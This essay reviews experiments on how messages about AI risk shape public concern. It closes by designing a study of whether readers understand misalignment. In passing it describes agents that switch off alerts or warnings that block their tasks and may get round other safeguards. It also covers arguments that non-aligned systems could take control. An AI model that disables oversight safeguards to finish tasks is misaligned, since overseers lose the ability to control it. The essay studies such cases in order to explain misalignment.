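The best-known test of messages about AI risk ranked them by how well they might move people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

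Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, whose scores also varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One badly received message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for mental health, which would have been about zero without it.

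A zero means that people picked the messages as best and worst about equally often. The simplest score of this kind is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

The test shows which messages people prefer, but not how much any message would change what they do. In each question, people choose one best and one worst message, so the results only rank the messages against each other. The ranking could be the same whether all six themes would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. The test also had no comparison group that read nothing, and nobody had to sign anything.

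The focus groups are a reason to interpret the result for jobs cautiously. Participants cared deeply about their work, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A person can therefore find a message about jobs very compelling and respond by learning new skills rather than by seeking political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public. They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. They plan to start with harms people already care about and use the resulting public pressure to win broad rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the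 campaign could get no further than something like parental controls for chatbots.

The plan could work even if no one learns what misalignment is. A parent who demands safety tests because of a chatbot's effect on teenagers may help get a dangerous agent tested too. But the same parent may see no need for that test once the company promises its office software never talks to children.

### Would the ranking be the same now?

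Part of the case against talking about extinction is out of date. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady and that years of warnings had not mobilised the public. Concern has since risen. The danger is also less abstract now that people can read about the break-in at Hugging Face.

The themes may still rank in the same order. In spring 2026, far more Americans were very concerned about job losses than about the end of the human race. Concern about extinction could have grown a good deal and still come last in a forced ranking. Only repeating the test would show whether the order has changed.

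More recent evidence suggests that campaigners may not have to choose between current problems and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story supporting safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, turns to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes.

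These were focus groups, so they can't show that this order works better than the reverse. The story also puts a misaligned model between present-day harms and catastrophes caused by people, and a listener could approve of the whole sequence without noticing that the causes differ.

### Whether one fear displaces another

Some critics object to warnings about extinction because they think these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake images. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered experiments (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

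Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group in the third experiment still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

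One result in the second experiment did look like distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

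The experiments are strong evidence that worrying about one AI risk doesn't make readers worry less about others, at least right after they read a few headlines. Legislatures and newspapers may be different, because a committee that spends its week on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, distinguishes individuals from institutions and leaves open whether risks compete for attention in institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also covers policy and public debate. It finds the claim that extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported there too, since attention to those harms did not shrink as talk of extinction grew.

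Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so a campaigner can't learn from their results whether headlines about extinction leave readers with an accurate idea of how it might happen. A reader could rate AI as more capable of catastrophe while imagining killer robots like the Terminator.

### What a full article can do

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. The single sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested in 2020 barely changed support for AI. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used mock news articles of just over 400 words instead. In May 2024, 829 Americans read an article about the benefits of AI, 877 read one about its risks, and 1,330 read only a short definition. Both articles covered topics such as health care, jobs, public safety and education.

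On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits raised people's expectations of AI's effects on their lives by 0.40 points, and the one about risks lowered them by 0.80. The article about risks also reduced support for developing AI further, but it increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations. The article about benefits did not reduce support for regulation. Here the same text affected concern and policy views differently, perhaps because many people already wanted regulation before reading.

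The experiment may slightly exaggerate the effect of an ordinary article because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. They could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read.

It is also hard to tell which part of the article about risks alarmed readers. The article mentioned serious errors, surveillance, pupils who no longer learn to write, and harm done by unfeeling robots. The last is the cold machine of fiction, but the researchers say they can't separate its effect from that of the other topics. An article can evidently raise both concern about AI and support for regulation without describing misalignment accurately.

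Noah Wilson tested an explanation closer to misalignment in a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum. People read a three-minute article based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell an honest candidate from one who only wants to please or one who has their own plans. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

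The analogy is promising because it explains why good behaviour in an interview or a safety test may not last. But the pilot's participants reported their own changes of mind, which is less reliable evidence than a comparison with people who had read something else. Nobody knows whether they understood the point about testing or just thought that putting a child in charge of a company sounded dangerous.

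### "Algorithm", "robot" or "AI"

The name given to a machine can by itself change how people imagine it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave 397 people, most of them British, one of ten names for a system that makes or supports decisions, and no other information about it.

The name "artificial intelligence" made the system seem more humanlike than most of the other names did, especially "computer" and "computer program". It also made the system seem less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" did. The result for "robot" is surprising, given how many films show robots that nobody can control. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine switching off a machine they can see. The choice of name explained about 14% of the variation in how controllable and how humanlike the system seemed, which is a lot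 for a single term.

The system's name did not reliably affect whether people thought it could do 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, better than a human. In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated staff by analysing their phone calls. They generally considered the decision fairer and trusted it more when the system was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence".

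No name got the most favourable ratings for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating staff but the least favourable for assigning maintenance work. So neither a company that wants its software to seem harmless nor a campaigner who wants it to seem dangerous can rely on one term for every use.

Langer and colleagues measured impressions of the system, trust and fairness, so their experiments don't show which name would help people understand misalignment. "Computer program" might make readers less likely to imagine a resentful machine but more likely to assume that it only does what a programmer wrote. "AI" avoids that assumption but may encourage readers to imagine a resentful machine.

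### Does "it thinks" make a difference?

Critics of humanlike language about AI often assume that it misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half read a version with humanlike language and half read a version without it. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

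Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that a text has little or no effect.

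For the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence was weaker for the articles about language models alone, and inconclusive on losing control and on how responsible the AI itself is, the two measures most relevant to misalignment.

Another 97 people read a packet of published articles warning about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000. The result for losing control of AI was again inconclusive, but the group was small and the questions about control differed before and after reading, so the study could have missed a real change.

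There was also some evidence that people who read the warnings described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. If that result holds up, a warning could encourage anthropomorphism even when it is written to avoid doing so.

Langer and colleagues found that the name given to a machine affects how people judge it, while Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording has little effect. The results probably differ because participants had different amounts of other information. Someone told only that a "robot" evaluated an employee has to guess what the machine is like, whereas someone given eight pages to read can judge it by what they report. The effect of wording also depends on which outcome is measured. In a German experiment published in 2026, 862 people read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information, and machine-like wording made them trust it more.

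Writers explaining misalignment can therefore say that an agent "tried" to finish its work without much risk of immediately changing readers' views, as long as the rest of the text makes clear what happened. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could still build up when people encounter such language every day, which a single-session study can't measure.

### Arguments about people and arguments about machines

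An informal poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, comes closest to comparing misuse, loss of control and misalignment. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), also by AI Impacts, sets out different routes to disaster. In the argument about "competent non-aligned agents", people build capable systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to the systems. The argument doesn't require the systems to hate anyone. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will help people develop other dangerous technologies and make them more widely available.

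In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave people largely powerless. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again. The main poll had 500 participants and 11 texts, including a control text that was presented as being about a threat to humanity but contained only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

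| How the text did at raising estimates | Texts |
|---|---|
| Best | People using AI for ends that others would consider catastrophic; catastrophic tools; change too fast for people to control |
| Next | AI as a second, superior species; competent non-aligned agents; people handing over decisions to better decision-makers |
| Poorly | Systems nobody understands; competition between many agents; the sheer size of AI's impact; the control text about music |
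| Worst | Experts think the risk is substantial |

Arguments about people and ordinary human processes therefore did better than arguments about dangerous new agents. This fits the September 2026 poll in which more Americans chose misuse than autonomous agents as their greater concern. We would also expect this result if people find a bad person easier to imagine than a machine with the wrong goal.

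The differences may not mean much, however, because only about 45 people read each text. Across all the texts, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The text about music was among the three most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The argument from expert opinion may have failed because the experts' figure reassured many participants. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of a worrying estimate. Participants' own first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

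Counterarguments had a larger effect. In an early round with 40 people, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose slightly on average. A teacher would still have good reason to include objections, even if a campaigner might leave them out, because someone who has heard them may understand the argument better and still find it less convincing.

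The text about systems nobody understands raises the same difficulty. It explains the most about training, which readers need to know about to see why a patch might not fix the office agent. Yet it was one of the less effective texts at raising people's estimates. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument they had read, but people often think they understand something until they have to use it.

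### An hour with a speaker

Objections don't always reduce concern. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same questions before and after the event.

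The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe loss of human power rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

Estimates may have risen because Soares could answer each objection as it came up, unlike the lists in the AI Impacts poll. But the audiences were also very different. People who go to a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, and Soares was one of the two people who analysed the results.

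Participants, especially newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity, and it may be, but confidence is a poor measure of understanding. Bill, for example, was confident enough in his theory of the thermostat to run his heating by it. A newcomer who left the hall certain that AI systems will hate us would have counted as a success on every question in the survey.

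### What nobody has measured

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a description of AI risk corrects people's beliefs about misalignment. None seems to have compared otherwise similar texts that attribute the risk to a hostile machine, misuse, an unexplained loss of control, or a wrong goal pursued without malice. Hou and colleagues gave their readers a comprehension test, but used it to exclude people who had not read carefully, not to compare how well different texts explained their subject.

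Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, come closest to a suitable measure. They gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso and asked what could go wrong and why. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts judged which kinds each scenario showed. Participants were good at recognising failures visible in a chatbot's writing, such as invented facts, but often missed those that came from the developer's decisions about data and design.

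Misalignment also begins in development, so people may overlook it for the same reason. Li and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would help, but their method could be used to find out.

### Designing the missing experiment

The experiment could use the story of the insurance office. All participants except a control group would read an article of about 400 words on the same Saturday night, with the same wrong decisions and the same number of affected customers. Only the explanation would differ:

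- In the hostile version, the agent resented its supervisors and wanted to be rid of them.
- In the misuse version, the manager told the agent to switch off the alert.
- In the loss-of-control version, the article warns that AI is escaping human control but doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.
- In the wrong-goal version, training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and rarely penalised it for removing obstacles.

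The control group would read an equally long article about insurance that doesn't mention AI. The articles would have to present the incident as fictional, and the researchers would have to explain at the end which version describes misalignment.

The comprehension questions should be about a new case, because asking what happened in the office would only test whether participants remember the version they read. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might switch off a warning that stops it from giving nurses too many hours. Participants would learn that nobody told it to, that engineers found no bug, and that its training had rewarded it for filling shifts. They would first explain in their own words why the agent did it, since people often can't describe their folk models when asked directly. Then they would answer questions like these.

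| Question | Best answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Could an agent without feelings have a reason to avoid being switched off? | Yes, if it could not finish its task while off | Danger requires hostility |
| If its next task doesn't trigger the warning, will it probably switch the warning off anyway? | No | The agent has a grudge |
| The agent can explain exactly what the hospital wanted. Does that mean it will do it? | No | Understanding an order means following it |
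| If engineers protect this warning, is the problem solved? | No, the agent may get round another safeguard | Misalignment is an ordinary bug |

Participants should also judge cases of misuse and malfunction. Otherwise an article could appear to work just because its readers now blame everything on misalignment. A simple score would be

discrimination = share of misalignment cases recognised − share of other cases mistaken for misalignment

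A reader who recognises 90% of the misalignment cases but also sees misalignment in 80% of the other cases scores only 10 points, the difference between the two rates. A reader who recognises 70% and is wrong about 20% of the others scores 50 and understands the idea much better.

Survey experiments should ask about concern and policy support separately. The policies should include some that would help with misalignment, such as putting the off switch out of the agent's reach, and some that would not, such as banning robots with human faces. A good explanation might shift support towards measures that would work without changing total support for regulation. Asking people about their ideas of machine minds a week or so before they read an article would also help show whether it worries those who thought unfeeling machines were safe and calms those who expected a revolt.

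The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, is

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, typical of the small effects in this field, requires about 400 people per group, or 2,000 across five groups. With 45 people per text, as in the AI Impacts poll, only a difference of about 0.6 or more would be reasonably easy to detect. If 30% of participants did not return for a follow-up, researchers would need to recruit about 2,900 to end up with 2,000.

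The follow-up should come at least a month later, with new cases and no reminder of the article. In most of the experiments on AI messages, participants answered questions within minutes of reading, when they could still repeat phrases from the text. Bill forgot his improved theory of the furnace within seven months, so a second follow-up after half a year would be worth the extra cost.
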